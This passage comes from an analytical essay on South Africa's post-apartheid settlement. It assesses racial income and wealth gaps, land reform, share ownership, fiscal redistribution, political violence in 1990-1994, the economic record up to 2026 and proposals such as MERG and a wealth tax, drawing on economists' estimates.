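Most black South Africans gained much less than the richest tenth among them, whose real income almost tripled between 1993 and 2019. The real income of the poorer half rose by 40 to 50 percent. The average income of the richest tenth was about 9 times that of the other nine-tenths in 1993 and about 16 times in 2019. Czajka and Gethin calculate that if the richest tenth's income had grown only as fast as that of the tenth below it, the average white income would still have been 12.3 times the average black income in 2019. On that calculation, the fast growth at the top explains nearly half of the narrowing of the racial income gap.

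The richest tenth of black South Africans included nearly five million people in 2019. They look like the new elite that Terreblanche and Moeletsi Mbeki describe, but there were far too many of them to have lived on empowerment deals. Salaries from the civil service and from jobs that apartheid had reserved for whites must account for much of the increase. Czajka and Gethin say they cannot tell how much came from the end of discrimination and how much from policies that favoured black applicants and firms.

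A World Bank report attributed 41 percent of South Africa's income inequality to race, according to The Independent's *South Africa is the most unequal country in the world*.

Estimates of wealth by race are less reliable. In one chart, Czajka and Gethin show average white wealth falling from 38 times average black wealth in 1993 to 16 times in 2019, but in their text they give 35 and 12. Their estimate that black South Africans owned 6 percent as much as whites on average in 2019 fits the chart better. If 16 is right, whites owned a little under 60 percent of the two groups' combined wealth in 2019, down from nearly 90 percent in 1993. But the racial breakdown comes from surveys, which rarely reach the very rich. If the people they miss are mostly white, the white share fell by less than this.

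### Terreblanche's Gini coefficient

Terreblanche writes that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.66 to 0.70 after apartheid. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. By his figures, that gap grew from 1.32 to 1.40 times the average income.

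Terreblanche's figures match the estimates that Murray Leibbrandt and other economists at the University of Cape Town made from household surveys for 1993 and 2008. They are right for those years, but they stop close to the peak in inequality. Czajka and Gethin find that the Gini coefficient for income before government redistribution rose from 0.80 in 1993 to 0.86 in the mid-2000s, then fell to 0.81 by 2019. Their estimates are higher throughout because they adjust for rich people whom surveys miss and include profits that companies keep. Comparing Terreblanche's 0.66 with their 0.81 would therefore wrongly suggest a large increase in inequality.

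The improvement may have stopped since then. According to The Herald, the World Inequality Report shows that the average income of the top tenth rose from 103 to 118 times that of the bottom half between 2014 and 2024. Czajka and Gethin's income shares imply that this ratio was about 93 in 1993, 178 in 2007 and 112 in 2019.

A Gini coefficient cannot support a claim about race, because it would stay the same if a white family and a black family exchanged incomes.

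### Farmland

In 1995 the government set a target of moving 30 percent of white-owned farmland to black farmers by buying from owners who were willing to sell. It has moved between 12 and 20 percent, according to the political scientist Alex Dyzenhaus in allAfrica's *How White Farmers Still Dominate Land Ownership in South Africa* (2026). Black farmers do not own all of that land, because since 2006 the state has kept the title to much of what it buys and leased the farms out. Tenants cannot sell the land or borrow against it.

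A government audit published in 2017 found that, of the farmland held by individuals, whites owned 72 percent and Africans 4 percent. Critics often quote these figures, but the audit gave no racial breakdown for land belonging to trusts and companies, which together held more than half of all private land.

Dyzenhaus held long interviews with white commercial farmers and with black farmers who had received land, to learn why white farmers sold to the land reform programme or refused to. In the Free State, he interviewed ten white farmers who lived beside the zones that used to separate black towns from white countryside. They feared livestock theft, and the programme let them sell to the state at a good price and move further away. In areas that already had many black farmers, some white farmers used the programme to bring black partners into their own businesses. He concludes that redistribution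 can reinforce old divisions where land ownership is very unequal.

Ten interviews can show that some farmers sold for this reason, but not how many did. Whatever the number, a farmer who sells at the market price has exchanged land for money and is no poorer. The government could therefore have met its 30 percent target and changed who farmed the land without reducing the former owners' wealth.

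### Who owns the listed companies

The lowest estimate of black ownership on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange is 3 percent. Reddy considers a 2017 estimate of about 10 percent more reputable. The exchange's own study of its hundred largest companies at the end of 2013 found 23 percent, including 13 percentage points held through pension funds, unit trusts and life insurance.

The treatment of pension funds explains much of the difference. A black teacher who belongs to the Government Employees Pension Fund will get a pension that depends on her salary and years of service. The fund's shares help pay for it, but she can't sell or vote them. The Public Investment Corporation, a state-owned asset manager, does that on the fund's behalf. An analyst studying who benefits from companies has reason to count part of the fund as black-owned, while one studying who controls them has reason to leave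 it out. Either choice is defensible if the analyst treats white savers the same way.

Another confusion arises because foreigners own around half of the market, as Reddy points out, and it is unclear whether to count their shares in the total. If black South Africans own R10 of every R100 of shares and foreigners own R50, then the black share is 10 percent of the whole market but 20 percent of the part that South Africans own. The remaining R40 includes shares held by the state and by pension funds with black members, so white South Africans own less than R40, though people who hear the 10 percent figure tend to assume that whites own the other 90 percent.

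Some estimates also count shares at full value even when the owner still owes a bank most of the purchase price. Reddy warns that the rules for calculating ownership on companies' empowerment scorecards can produce figures that differ a lot from actual ownership.

On any of these figures, black South Africans' share of the market is far smaller than their share of the population. But the six groups that controlled most of the market in 1991 no longer do. Reddy attributes the breakup of the conglomerates partly to pressure from the new government and partly to their wish to attract international investors. Pension funds and asset managers bought the pieces. He found that the vast majority of listed companies now have no single identifiable controller.

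The Rupert family still leads Remgro, which grew out of Rembrandt, and Sanlam and Old Mutual are still among South Africa's largest insurers. But the Belgium-based brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev bought the successor to South African Breweries in 2016.

The claim that the same corporations stayed dominant is much weaker than the claim that wealth stayed concentrated. Owners who sold their shares and invested the money abroad dropped out of the figures on South African share ownership but kept their fortunes.

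### The "white monopoly capital" debate

The phrase "white monopoly capital" became famous in 2016 and 2017, when the British public relations firm Bell Pottinger promoted it for the Guptas, a business family at the centre of corruption under President Jacob Zuma. Bell Pottinger wanted South Africans to see the corruption stories as an attack by white business on people who were changing the economy. It caught on because it fitted what many people already believed, and people kept using it after the firm closed.

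Some on the left took the idea of white monopoly capital seriously as economics. Chris Malikane, an academic at the University of the Witwatersrand, called it the dominant force in the country and urged workers to side with black businesspeople who depended on government contracts. Jeremy Cronin and Alex Mashilo of the Communist Party replied that capital has no colour and that Malikane had not shown what workers would gain from backing a parasitic business class.

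Reddy criticises both sides for not looking closely at who runs the companies. He argues that the phrase is useful only if whites monopolise power in a large set of firms, those firms act together, and white control explains what they do politically. By his count, just over 37 percent of the directors of listed companies in 2023 were black, in the broad sense that includes Coloured and Indian people, and the figure was 45.6 percent in the 30 largest companies. Only 35 of 230 companies had boards that were less than 15 percent black. He thinks a white political programme would be very hard to pursue through these companies, because their black and white directors depend on the same companies for their money.

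He also looked at the boards of 613 investors with large stakes in listed companies, and again about 37 percent of the directors were black. That result is less reliable because he had information on only about a third of the investors, and those with good figures are more likely to publish them.

Executives, rather than directors, run companies from day to day, and they are mostly white. According to the Parliament of South Africa, whites held 61.1 percent of top management posts in the 2024 reporting period, Africans 18 percent, Indians 11.9 percent and Coloured people 6.2 percent. By Reddy's broad definition, 36 percent of top managers were therefore black, close to his figure for boards. Africans make up more than four-fifths of the population but held less than a fifth of the posts.

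White and Indian people, and men, still dominated top and senior management in 2025, according to the Commission for Employment Equity in the South African Government's *Employment and Labour on labour market structure remaining hierarchical*. The Commission's figures cover only employers with 50 or more workers, according to TimesLIVE's *White and Indian men still dominate SA’s top management roles* (2026).

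Reddy concedes that whites hold more than their share of top executive jobs. His evidence still counts heavily against the idea that a white bloc runs the economy for racial ends, but much less against the elite-pact critique. Terreblanche and Mbeki argue that white owners protected themselves by bringing black leaders into business. If they are right, one would expect to find a racially mixed elite with a common interest in profits. Reddy rejects their view of black directors as junior partners, since the early ones had real bargaining power. But he also writes that whites protected their interests while "conceding virtually nothing to well-founded demands for redistribution".

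### What the state takes and gives back

Reddy's remark fits ownership better than it fits the budget. About 18 million South Africans receive social grants, The Herald reports. The two largest, the old-age grant and the child support grant, go to people below an income limit. New Left Review, which is generally scathing about the period, credits the state with raising black pensions to the level that only whites used to get. The state spends even more on schools and health care, about 14 percent of national income in 2019, compared with 5 percent on social protection.

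Economists measure the combined effect of taxes and state spending with a fiscal-incidence study. They start with each household's income before taxes, subtract the taxes it bears, and add its grants and a share of what the state spends on services. To do this, they have to make assumptions about who ultimately pays each tax. Czajka and Gethin, for instance, assume that shareholders bear the tax on company profits and that shoppers bear value-added tax.

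By one estimate, the poorest half of South Africans had 3.1 percent of national income before taxes and transfers in 2019 and 17 percent afterwards, while the richest tenth's share fell from 69.2 percent to 48.8 percent. In 1993 taxes and government spending lowered the Gini coefficient by about 16 points (0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1), and by 2019 they lowered it by about 22. A survey-based World Bank study of the 2010 budget year found that they lowered it from 0.77 to 0.59. Few developing countries redistribute as much, but South Africa starts from such extreme inequality that it is still among the most unequal countries afterwards.

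Nearly all of this comes from government spending. The tax system by itself is hard on the poor, because value-added tax and municipal charges take a large share of very small incomes. Poor households pay some of these taxes and charges out of their grants.

The studies value services by what they cost, so they credit pupils with a share of their teachers' salaries even if the school teaches them very little. When only direct taxes and cash grants are counted, the reduction in the Gini coefficient is much smaller, at about 6 points in 1993 and 9 in 2019.

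White South Africans paid more into the budget than they got back, both before and after the ANC took office in 1994. The difference was 13.4 percent of national income in 1993 and 12.3 percent in 2019, so the transfer between the races did not grow as a share of the economy under democracy. It rose from about a fifth of white income to 30 percent because whites received a smaller share of national income. Redistribution among black South Africans did grow. The richest tenth of them gained slightly from the budget in 1993, but by 2019 they were paying in a net 6.5 percent of national income, and the other nine-tenths were receiving a net 19 percent.

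Terreblanche told SACSIS in 2013 that rating agencies would not let the government raise taxes any further. Czajka and Gethin put all taxes, including municipal charges, at 40.3 percent of national income that year and 43.3 percent in 2019, so the limit was less rigid than he thought. Two of the agencies downgraded South Africa's foreign debt to junk in 2017, but they were worried about political turmoil and rising debt rather than high taxes.

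### How owners pay the tax and keep the assets

A minority can pay a large part of the tax and still own most of the wealth because the state mainly taxes income and spending. Suppose a family owns R10 million in shares and property that earn 8 percent a year, or R800,000. Each year it pays R320,000 in tax, spends R380,000 and saves R100,000. After twenty years as one of the country's bigger taxpayers, it has paid at least R6.4 million in tax, and its wealth has grown to at least R12 million.

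In 2019 South Africa's personal income tax raised 11.2 percent of national income and value-added tax raised 8 percent. Estate duty, the tax on what people leave when they die, raised 0.1 percent, although household wealth was more than two and a half times national income. Municipal property rates also tax assets, but Czajka and Gethin group them with charges for water and electricity, so their figures do not show how much the rates raise.

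People who live on grants spend them on food, transport and school clothes. The grants make them less poor but seldom leave enough to buy a house or shares. The proportion of South Africans living on less than R1,300 a month, in 2023 prices, fell from 57.5 percent in 2006 to 37.9 percent in 2023, according to The Herald, while the richest tenth's share of wealth hardly changed.

If white South Africans paid in about 13 percent of national income every year from 1993 to 2019, the total comes to about three and a half years of national income, more than all the household wealth in the country at any time in that period. This total is a poor measure of what owners gave up in the settlement, because much of it would have been due under any government that taxed the rich to pay for schools and clinics. They paid it out of what they earned each year, whereas the wealth tax that Terreblanche proposed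 in 1997 would have fallen on assets.

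## Did the settlement bring peace and growth?

The settlement's defenders have a strong case on peace and a weaker one on growth. Political killings fell by 60 percent in the month after the April 1994 election and kept falling. Income per head rose for about fourteen years but has hardly grown since 2008. In late 2026, a third of the workforce was unemployed.

The defenders argue that compromise averted a civil war and kept the civil service, the courts and the large companies working, so the new government had money for the pensions, clinics, houses and electricity that apartheid had denied to most people. Joe Slovo argued from the left in 1992 that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy and could not dictate terms. De Klerk maintained for the rest of his life that negotiation had saved the country from catastrophe. Alan Hirsch made the economic argument in *Season of Hope* by asking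 whether there was any point in redistributing "a shrinking patrimony, with everyone getting poorer", a passage he quotes again in his work with Levy and colleagues. Even Kasrils, who regrets the economic terms, thinks the danger of war was real.

The state kept working. Levy and colleagues cite a World Bank index that put South Africa in the 83rd percentile for government effectiveness in 1996, about level with Italy and France, while Brazil was in the 51st and Turkey in the 56th. The index measures perceptions, and this state had been effective mainly for whites. But South Africa avoided what happened in Angola and Mozambique, which lost most of their administrators and technicians within about a year of independence in 1975.

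### The killing between 1990 and 1994

Simpson, Mokwena and Segal (1992), in *Political Violence*, note that many people already described the conflict of the 1980s as an intensifying civil war. The years of negotiation were worse. *Political Violence in the Era of Negotiations and Transition, 1990-1994*, a chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's final report, cites a figure of about 14,000 political deaths between mid-1990 and the election. Simpson and Rauch (1993), in a chapter of the same title as the 1992 work, *Political Violence*, covering the following year, point out that dismantling formal apartheid also loosened the state's repressive controls.

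The most detailed count comes from the Human Rights Commission, an independent monitoring group in Johannesburg that later became the Human Rights Committee. Human Rights Watch gives the Commission's figure for 1992, and the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1994* (1995) gives those for 1993 and 1994. Coleman, in *A Crime Against Humanity*, gives monthly averages for later years.

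| Period | Political deaths | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 to December 1991 | about 4,400 | about 250 |
| 1992 | 3,499 | 292 |
| 1993 | 4,364 | 364 |
| January to April 1994 | 1,631 | 408 |
| May to December 1994 | 1,056 | 132 |
| 1995 | about 1,200 | 100 |
| 1996 | about 1,000 | 83 |

The figure of 4,400 deaths in the first row is an estimate. It is the group's total for the three years to June 1993, an average of 259 deaths a month, minus the deaths from 1992 onwards. The South African Institute of Race Relations, a liberal research body, recorded about 3,700 deaths in 1990 and 2,700 in 1991. Its provisional figure for 1994 was 12 percent below the other group's, which is a small difference compared with the fall in deaths after the election.

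About nine-tenths of the deaths in the three years to June 1993 were in Natal and the region around Johannesburg and Pretoria. Supporters of the ANC and Inkatha did most of the killing. They had been fighting in Natal for about five years when Inkatha became a national party in July 1990. Inkatha then began to recruit around Johannesburg, where many of its supporters were migrant workers living in hostels. Attacks on commuter trains there had killed some 400 people by June 1993. By then the worst of the fighting had moved back to Natal, whose share of the deaths rose from 33 to 53 percent in a year, according to South African History Online.

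The security forces killed people and helped others to kill. In March 1990 police fired without warning on protesters at Sebokeng, south of Johannesburg, killing 17 people. The monitoring group attributed 518 deaths to the security forces in the two years to June 1993, most of them during crowd policing. In March 1994 a judicial commission under Richard Goldstone published evidence that senior police officers had supplied weapons to Inkatha. This complicates the defence of the settlement, because the ANC was making concessions partly to stop violence that some of the government's officers were encouraging. De Klerk had a duty to stop those officers whatever the ANC conceded.

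The white far right killed far fewer people. Coleman attributes 85 bombings and 48 deaths to it in the ten months before the vote. Those deaths were about 1 percent of all political deaths in that period, but people feared what the far right might do next. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, claimed that he could raise tens of thousands of trained men, and nobody knew whether the army would fight them. In March 1994 about 1,500 right-wingers drove into Bophuthatswana, one of the nominally independent homelands, to protect its ruler, Lucas Mangope, from a popular uprising. They failed, and a homeland policeman shot some of them dead in front of television cameras. Within days Viljoen committed his new party to the election.

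### What the economic terms did for peace

On 19 April, eight days before the main voting day, Inkatha agreed to take part in the election. In return it got constitutional recognition for the Zulu monarchy and a promise of international mediation. Viljoen got a constitutional principle on self-determination and an agreement to discuss an Afrikaner homeland. The State Department attributed the decline in fighting to Inkatha's decision and the election itself. After the vote, the National Party received six of the 27 cabinet posts and Inkatha three. The army began to take in some 35,000 guerrillas and homeland soldiers alongside its own 65,000 members. The interim constitution also promised amnesty for political crimes, which mattered to officers who feared prosecution.

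Almost all of these terms were political. The main exception was a land transfer days before the election, when the KwaZulu homeland put about 2.8 million hectares into a trust under the Zulu king, with de Klerk's assent. Whether this helped bring Inkatha into the election is disputed. The trust protected the king and his chiefs rather than white farmers or mining companies.

The timing also suggests that protecting companies did little to stop the killing. The negotiators approved the property clause and an independent central bank in November 1993, but more than 400 people a month were still dying in the violence in the first four months of 1994. The young men on both sides of the fighting in the hostels and townships owned little, and they were not fighting over exchange controls.

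But the economic terms may have helped prevent a different war, between the new government and white South Africans. Mbeki, in *How democracy has led to economic stagnation* (2025), recalls asking Pik Botha, the former foreign minister, why the National Party had negotiated while it was still strong. Botha answered that the party thought it could hold back black resistance by force for another ten years, but that whites would not sacrifice their standard of living to preserve apartheid. People who cared that much about their standard of living might have fought a government that threatened their houses and savings, or they might have been too comfortable to fight at all. In a referendum in March 1992, about 69 percent of white voters supported continued negotiations. The parties did not agree on a property clause until more than a year later, but the voters knew that the National Party would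 insist on one.

The job and pension guarantees were the economic terms most likely to have kept the peace, because many of the people they protected had guns. Letting Anglo American move its listing to London in 1999 is less likely to have helped, because most of the killing had stopped five years earlier.

Peace came unevenly. KwaZulu-Natal accounted for 89 percent of political deaths in 1995 and 84 percent in 1996, by a count that leaves out conflicts over taxi routes, stolen livestock and the mines. In the rest of the country, political killing had almost ended. Ordinary crime was a greater danger throughout. *South Africa: After the Elections* estimated that criminal violence had killed four times as many people since 1990 as political violence. The murder rate fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and about 2011, then rose again to 42 per 100,000 people in 2021.

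### The economic record since 1985

Unemployment reached 33.7 percent, or 8.6 million people, in the third quarter of 2026, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Another 3.7 million wanted work but had given up looking. Polity's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026) reports that the number of unemployed rose from 5.2 million to 7.8 million in the ten years to the end of 2025, when four-fifths of them had been out of work for a long time.

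SAnews's *Economy grows by 0.4% in third quarter* (2026) reports a small recovery after a 0.1 percent fall in the second quarter of 2026. The Rio Times' *South Africa Returns to Growth at 0.4%* (2026) puts output 1.1 percent higher than a year earlier, but eNCA's *Number Of The Day* (2026) notes that the population grew faster, so output per person fell. Reserve Bank governor Lesetja Kganyago put investment at about 13 percent of output, one of the lowest rates in the world. The National Treasury said in a statement carried by allAfrica that government debt had peaked at 74.6 percent of GDP in 2025/26.

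| Measure | 1985 to 1994 | 1994 to 2008 | 2008 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | fell more than 1% a year | rose about 2% a year | flat or slightly down |
| Investment (% of GDP) | about 23 → 15 | about 15 → over 20 | over 20 → 13 |
| Inflation (yearly average, %) | about 14 | about 6 | about 5 (to 2025) |
| Government debt (% of GDP) | about 30 → nearly 50 | nearly 50 → about 27 | about 27 → 75 |
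| Unemployment (%) | no reliable national series | about 20 → 23 | about 23 → 34 |

The earlier figures are rounded from official statistics, and statisticians have changed their methods several times. In October 2026 they raised their estimate of the economy's size by about 5 percent, partly because they now counted more illegal mining. This lowered the peak debt ratio from 78.4 to 74.6 percent, although the government had not repaid any extra debt. The same revision cut growth in 2025 from 1.1 to 0.9 percent, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Plötzlich 400 Milliarden mehr! Südafrikas Wirtschaft sorgt für Staunen*. Interest payments are a better measure of the debt burden. They took 21.3 percent of the government's main revenue in 2024/25, according to SAnews' *Treasury tackles debt* (2026).

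The 1994 unemployment rate is the least certain figure. The official rate of about 20 percent left out people who had stopped looking for work, while the State Department put unemployment in the formal sector at about 46 percent. The rise since 2008 is much more certain because Statistics South Africa has used the same survey throughout.

### Where the growth before 2008 came from

South Africa's economy did much better in the first fourteen years of democracy than in the last ten of apartheid, but the settlement's economic terms explain only part of the improvement. Democracy ended the remaining sanctions and made it easier to borrow and trade abroad. The end of sanctions depended on majority rule, and foreign governments had not also required an independent central bank.

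Growth reached 5 percent a year only between 2005 and 2008, a decade after the settlement. By then demand from China had raised the prices of platinum, coal and iron ore, and South African households were borrowing heavily against rising house prices. Many other developing countries, with very different political histories, also grew quickly in those years. The boom therefore shows that the settlement was compatible with growth, but is little help in estimating how much growth the settlement caused.

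Inflation was already below 10 percent in 1993, before the ANC took office, and it was falling in much of the world. The fall in public debt owed more to the new government's choices. Roughly halving the debt ratio reduced the share of revenue spent on interest, which left more for grants, schools and clinics, and it allowed the government to borrow during the global financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The defenders can fairly credit the ANC's cautious budgets for this. But under those budgets, the government also spent less in the 1990s on building and repairing infrastructure the economy would later need.

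### Why the four bargains weakened

Levy and colleagues try to explain both the good years and the bad ones. They take a political settlement to be an agreement among a society's most powerful groups to accept its institutions because each group gets enough out of them. By this definition, a very unequal society can be stable if the same people hold power and wealth, as whites did at the height of apartheid. After 1994 most voters were poor and most of the wealth belonged to a minority, so the settlement depended on voters' belief that they would eventually become better off.

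The first of the four bargains, between owners and the new political leaders, weakened because many empowerment deals depended on personal connections, and ANC leaders began to fight over who would be included.

The second understanding was among the ANC's own leaders, who were supposed to settle their rivalries within the party and the government. Jacob Zuma's bitter contest with Thabo Mbeki for the leadership badly damaged it. After Zuma became president in 2009, powerful factions looted the state-owned companies.

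A third bargain was the promise that ordinary people could move up through education, jobs and an end to discrimination. But South Africa had few jobs that paid between a poverty income and a middle-class one. In Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Turkey in the early 2000s, a person 35 percent of the way down from the top of the income distribution received about half as much as a person 15 percent of the way down. In South Africa, the first person received less than 30 percent as much as the second. Government jobs became one of the main ways to cross this gap, which encouraged politicians to hand them out as favours. Levy and colleagues also argue that the ANC's alliance with the unions gave people with formal jobs more influence than people without them.

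The promise to reduce extreme poverty lasted longest. Governments kept extending grants and services into the 2010s, but these did not give recipients a way into the middle class.

Levy and colleagues explain why people stopped waiting with an image from the economist Albert Hirschman. A driver stuck in a tunnel feels better when the next lane starts to move, because he expects his own to move soon. If it never does, he becomes furious. White and newly rich black South Africans were the moving lane, and by the late 2000s many others had concluded that theirs was blocked. Levy and colleagues think that faster growth and better leadership, sustained over many years, might have kept people hopeful.

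The order of events partly supports this account. Zuma defeated Mbeki at the ANC's conference in December 2007, after three years of growth at about 5 percent, so the stagnation that followed cannot have caused the revolt. But some of Zuma's supporters had personal grievances against Mbeki and would have opposed him whatever the state of the economy. The theory is also hard to disprove, because Hirschman wrote that no particular event sets off the change from hope to anger, which lets its proponents place that change at almost any date. Hirsch also has a personal stake in the theory, because he helped to run economic policy during the hopeful years.

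### Who is to blame for the stagnation

Many South Africans blame the governments that came later. In his October 2026 budget speech, reproduced in Daily Maverick's *Medium-Term Budget Policy Statement* (2026), the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, said that state capture (the usual name for the corruption of the Zuma years), Covid-19, low growth and rising spending and debt had brought the country to "the brink of a fiscal crisis". Frans Cronje, a former head of the Institute of Race Relations, thinks the transition began well and blames Zuma's corruption and the left's influence over policy after 2007. The economy grew in 2006 and stalled in 2016, but the property clause and the central bank's independence were the same in both years, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference.

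The electricity shortage is harder to assign to one side. A government policy paper warned in 1998 that Eskom would run short of generating capacity by about 2007. Ministers delayed new power stations because they hoped private companies would build them, but electricity was so cheap that few companies were interested. Thabo Mbeki admitted in December 2007 that Eskom had been right and the government wrong, and severe blackouts followed within weeks. Corruption and badly built power stations then prolonged the shortage for more than fifteen years.

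The blackouts were mainly a failure of government. Nothing agreed in 1993 stopped ministers from letting Eskom build power stations earlier, and governments elsewhere with similar views maintained their electricity supply. But the ANC's new faith in private investment made the failure more likely, and a critic of the settlement can reasonably say that the hope for private power stations came from the same outlook as GEAR.

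Zuma's presidency does not fully explain the slow growth either. He left office in February 2018, and the worst of the blackouts ended in 2024, yet the economy was still growing at only about 1 percent a year in 2026. The damage from his presidency may take a long time to repair, and the pandemic and the rise in oil prices during the 2026 war also hurt the economy. But companies were still investing very little, which suggests that Zuma's honesty was not their only concern.

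Critics of the settlement reply that stagnation and distrust are its delayed effects. Cassim argues in an April 2026 TimesLIVE article that the settlement put peace before performance. On this account, companies met the letter of the empowerment rules while resisting deeper change, the state responded with blunter rules, and each side trusted the other less. Cassim points out that South Africa now has more than 550,000 registered private security officers, over three times the number of police. Turnout in national elections fell from about 87 percent in 1994 to 59 percent in 2024, which is also consistent with people giving up on shared institutions.

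Yet Cassim defends the sunset clauses as "stabilisers, not design flaws" and criticises later leaders for never replacing the arrangements of the 1990s with better ones. This is closer to blaming later governments than it first appears. The people who signed the original agreement are only partly responsible for harm that appears fifteen years later and that a competent government could have avoided.

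In his 2025 article, Moeletsi Mbeki gives a different explanation from the one he gave in 2009. He blames the economy's long dependence on cheap, unskilled labour and on minerals that are now in decline. Gold has become too deep to mine cheaply, synthetic diamonds are replacing natural ones, and cleaner energy and electric cars threaten demand for coal and platinum. He also blames democracy, which moved political power from the people who owned farms, mines, factories and banks to professionals and organised workers who owned none of them. The new rulers, he argues, used taxes and high public salaries to consume money that owners might have invested.

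Low investment and rising public debt since 2008 fit this argument, but the years before 2008 do not. The same professionals and unions had political power then, and they roughly halved the debt ratio while investment rose. Mbeki also assumes that owners would have invested the money at home if the state had left it with them, but the largest companies spent much of the late 1990s and the 2000s buying businesses abroad, with the government's permission.

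Mbeki traces the trouble to the separation of political power from ownership, as do Levy and colleagues. The elite-pact critics say the negotiators arranged this separation. Mbeki blames voters and officials who could tax wealth they did not own, while Levy and colleagues put more weight on the many people who could vote but had little chance of owning anything.

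## Could the majority have obtained more redistribution?

The majority could probably have obtained somewhat more redistribution, though less than many critics suppose. A small annual tax on large fortunes would have carried little risk and raised little money. A bigger programme of public investment might have worked, but its success would have depended on how capital owners reacted, and South Africa had almost no foreign currency to spare. Nationalising the mines and banks would have been far more dangerous.

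### The programme that ANC leaders dropped

The ANC alliance set up the Macroeconomic Research Group (MERG), a group of South African and foreign economists, to write an economic programme for the first democratic government. Padayachee writes that Scandinavian, American and European governments funded MERG through the ANC. If he is right about the American money, the US government was helping to fund an alternative to the policies that Terreblanche says it was pressing on the ANC.

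In its report *Making Democracy Work*, published late in 1993, MERG proposed that the state lead the first phase of growth by investing in houses, schools, clinics, electricity and roads. This would create jobs and orders for private firms, which MERG expected to invest more themselves in a second phase. MERG projected growth of about 5 percent a year by 2004 and about 300,000 new jobs a year. It also wanted a national minimum wage and a central bank that answered to the elected government.

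The programme's financing was cautious on paper. The economists expected growth to bring in much of the revenue, and used a model of the economy to check that the budget deficit, inflation and the trade balance stayed within limits they thought safe. Padayachee places the programme, which was far from Bond's socialism, in a "left-social democratic" tradition.

MERG's targets were more modest than GEAR's. The two plans differed mainly over who had to invest first. GEAR relied on private companies to do so, and most did not. Under MERG, the state had to build a great deal quickly and well, and nobody knows whether it could have.

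ANC leaders rejected the programme at the Rosebank Hotel in Johannesburg on 3 December 1993. The South African side signed the letter of intent to the IMF the same day, according to Padayachee and Fine's *The role and influence of the IMF on economic policy* (2018). The shared date makes it look as if the ANC was choosing between two programmes, but it does not show that the IMF demanded the choice.

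Some of MERG's ideas survived in the Reconstruction and Development Programme, and the government subsidised more than a million houses, though later than it had promised. But the plan to make public investment the main source of growth disappeared.

### Terreblanche's wealth tax

At the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, Terreblanche proposed a wealth tax of 0.5 percent a year, for ten to twenty years, on people with net assets of more than R2 million. The money would have gone into a restitution fund for the poor.

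The tax would have cost the rich very little. A family with R10 million would have paid at most R50,000 a year. If its assets earned 8 percent, the tax would have taken one-sixteenth of the return, so the fortune could still have grown. Twenty years of the tax, discounted at 8 percent, would have come to about 5 percent of a person's initial assets. Few people would have emigrated or broken the exchange-control laws to save that much, although some would have hidden or undervalued their assets.

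The tax would also have raised little. Household wealth in 2019 was about two and a half times national income. If the ratio was similar in 1997, and people above the threshold held half of all household wealth, the 0.5 percent tax would have raised about 0.6 percent of national income a year (0.5 percent × ½ × 2.5). That is perhaps an eighth of the four or five percent of GDP that he later said the country needed for better public services.

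Higher rates would have raised more. *A Wealth Tax for South Africa* (Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin, 2021) estimates that a progressive tax on the richest 1 percent could collect between 1.5 and 3.5 percent of GDP. But its rates are several times Terreblanche's and would also give owners a much stronger incentive to avoid the tax.

The commission's 1998 report listed a wealth tax among several ways business could contribute, along with a one-off levy on companies and a donation of 1 percent of each listed company's market value. The government adopted none of them. President Thabo Mbeki told Parliament in April 2003 that it would not be right to impose a wealth tax on corporations. In 2018 a government committee led by Judge Dennis Davis advised against an annual wealth tax until officials knew more about what people owned.

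### The economists who thought it unaffordable

In 1991 the economist Terence Moll attacked the ANC's early thinking in "Growth through redistribution: a dangerous fantasy?" He had Latin America in mind. In Peru, for example, Alan García's government raised wages, controlled prices and limited its debt payments after 1985. The economy boomed for two years. Then the country ran out of foreign currency, and by 1990 it had hyperinflation and real wages far below their starting level, with the people García had meant to help among those who lost most.

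MERG's economists set limits on deficits and inflation partly because they knew this history. Moll's argument is therefore stronger against the 1990 slogan than against the 1993 programme. But governments often exceed the limits their economists set, and a new government facing enormous needs would have been under great pressure to do so.

In 1992, the IMF's first major report on South Africa since the unbanning of the ANC recommended freer trade and a gradual end to exchange controls to promote growth. Padayachee and Fine call the report predictable and pessimistic. In 1993, IMF staff estimated that reaching full equality would require an extra 11 percent of GDP in social spending. Terreblanche was asking for roughly a third of that increase, and the estimate does not show whether South Africa could have afforded it.

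Debt was a more serious objection. Government debt was nearly 50 percent of GDP by the mid-1990s, and interest rates were high. Suppose the real interest rate is 5 percent, the economy grows by 3 percent a year, and the budget balances apart from interest. If the government then borrows to spend an extra 4 percent of GDP every year, debt reaches about 76 percent of GDP after five years. Even if the spending raises growth to 5 percent, debt reaches 70 percent. A lasting programme on that scale needed higher taxes, and the ANC was unwilling to raise them by that much.

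The state also had trouble spending its money. The new government was merging the homeland administrations with the old provincial ones, and in its first years it left a large part of its reconstruction fund unspent. It was short of engineers, managers and working local councils, and MERG's plan would have run into the same shortage. More money would have helped some poor people quickly, especially through pensions and grants, which the state already paid, but houses and clinics would have taken longer.

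### How much money could leave

The apartheid government had already seen the damage foreign lenders could do by withdrawing credit. At the end of July 1985, days after President Botha declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. South Africa owed foreigners about $24 billion, most of it due within a year, and could not repay everyone at once. The rand fell sharply. The government closed the stock and currency markets for several days and then froze repayments on about $14 billion.

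Chase left because it was worried about its money and about American customers who disliked its business with apartheid South Africa. No one had to make a bargain with the bank, and each lender that left gave the others another reason to go. A left-wing ANC government could have set off a similar withdrawal without any company intending to punish it.

According to the Reserve Bank's figures, South Africa had a net capital outflow of about R50 billion between 1985 and mid-1994, including about R15 billion in 1993 alone, or more than 3 percent of GDP. Reserves covered only a few weeks of imports. The Reserve Bank had also promised to deliver about $25 billion in the future at agreed prices, and it did not have the dollars. The IMF loan of $850 million was small compared with that commitment.

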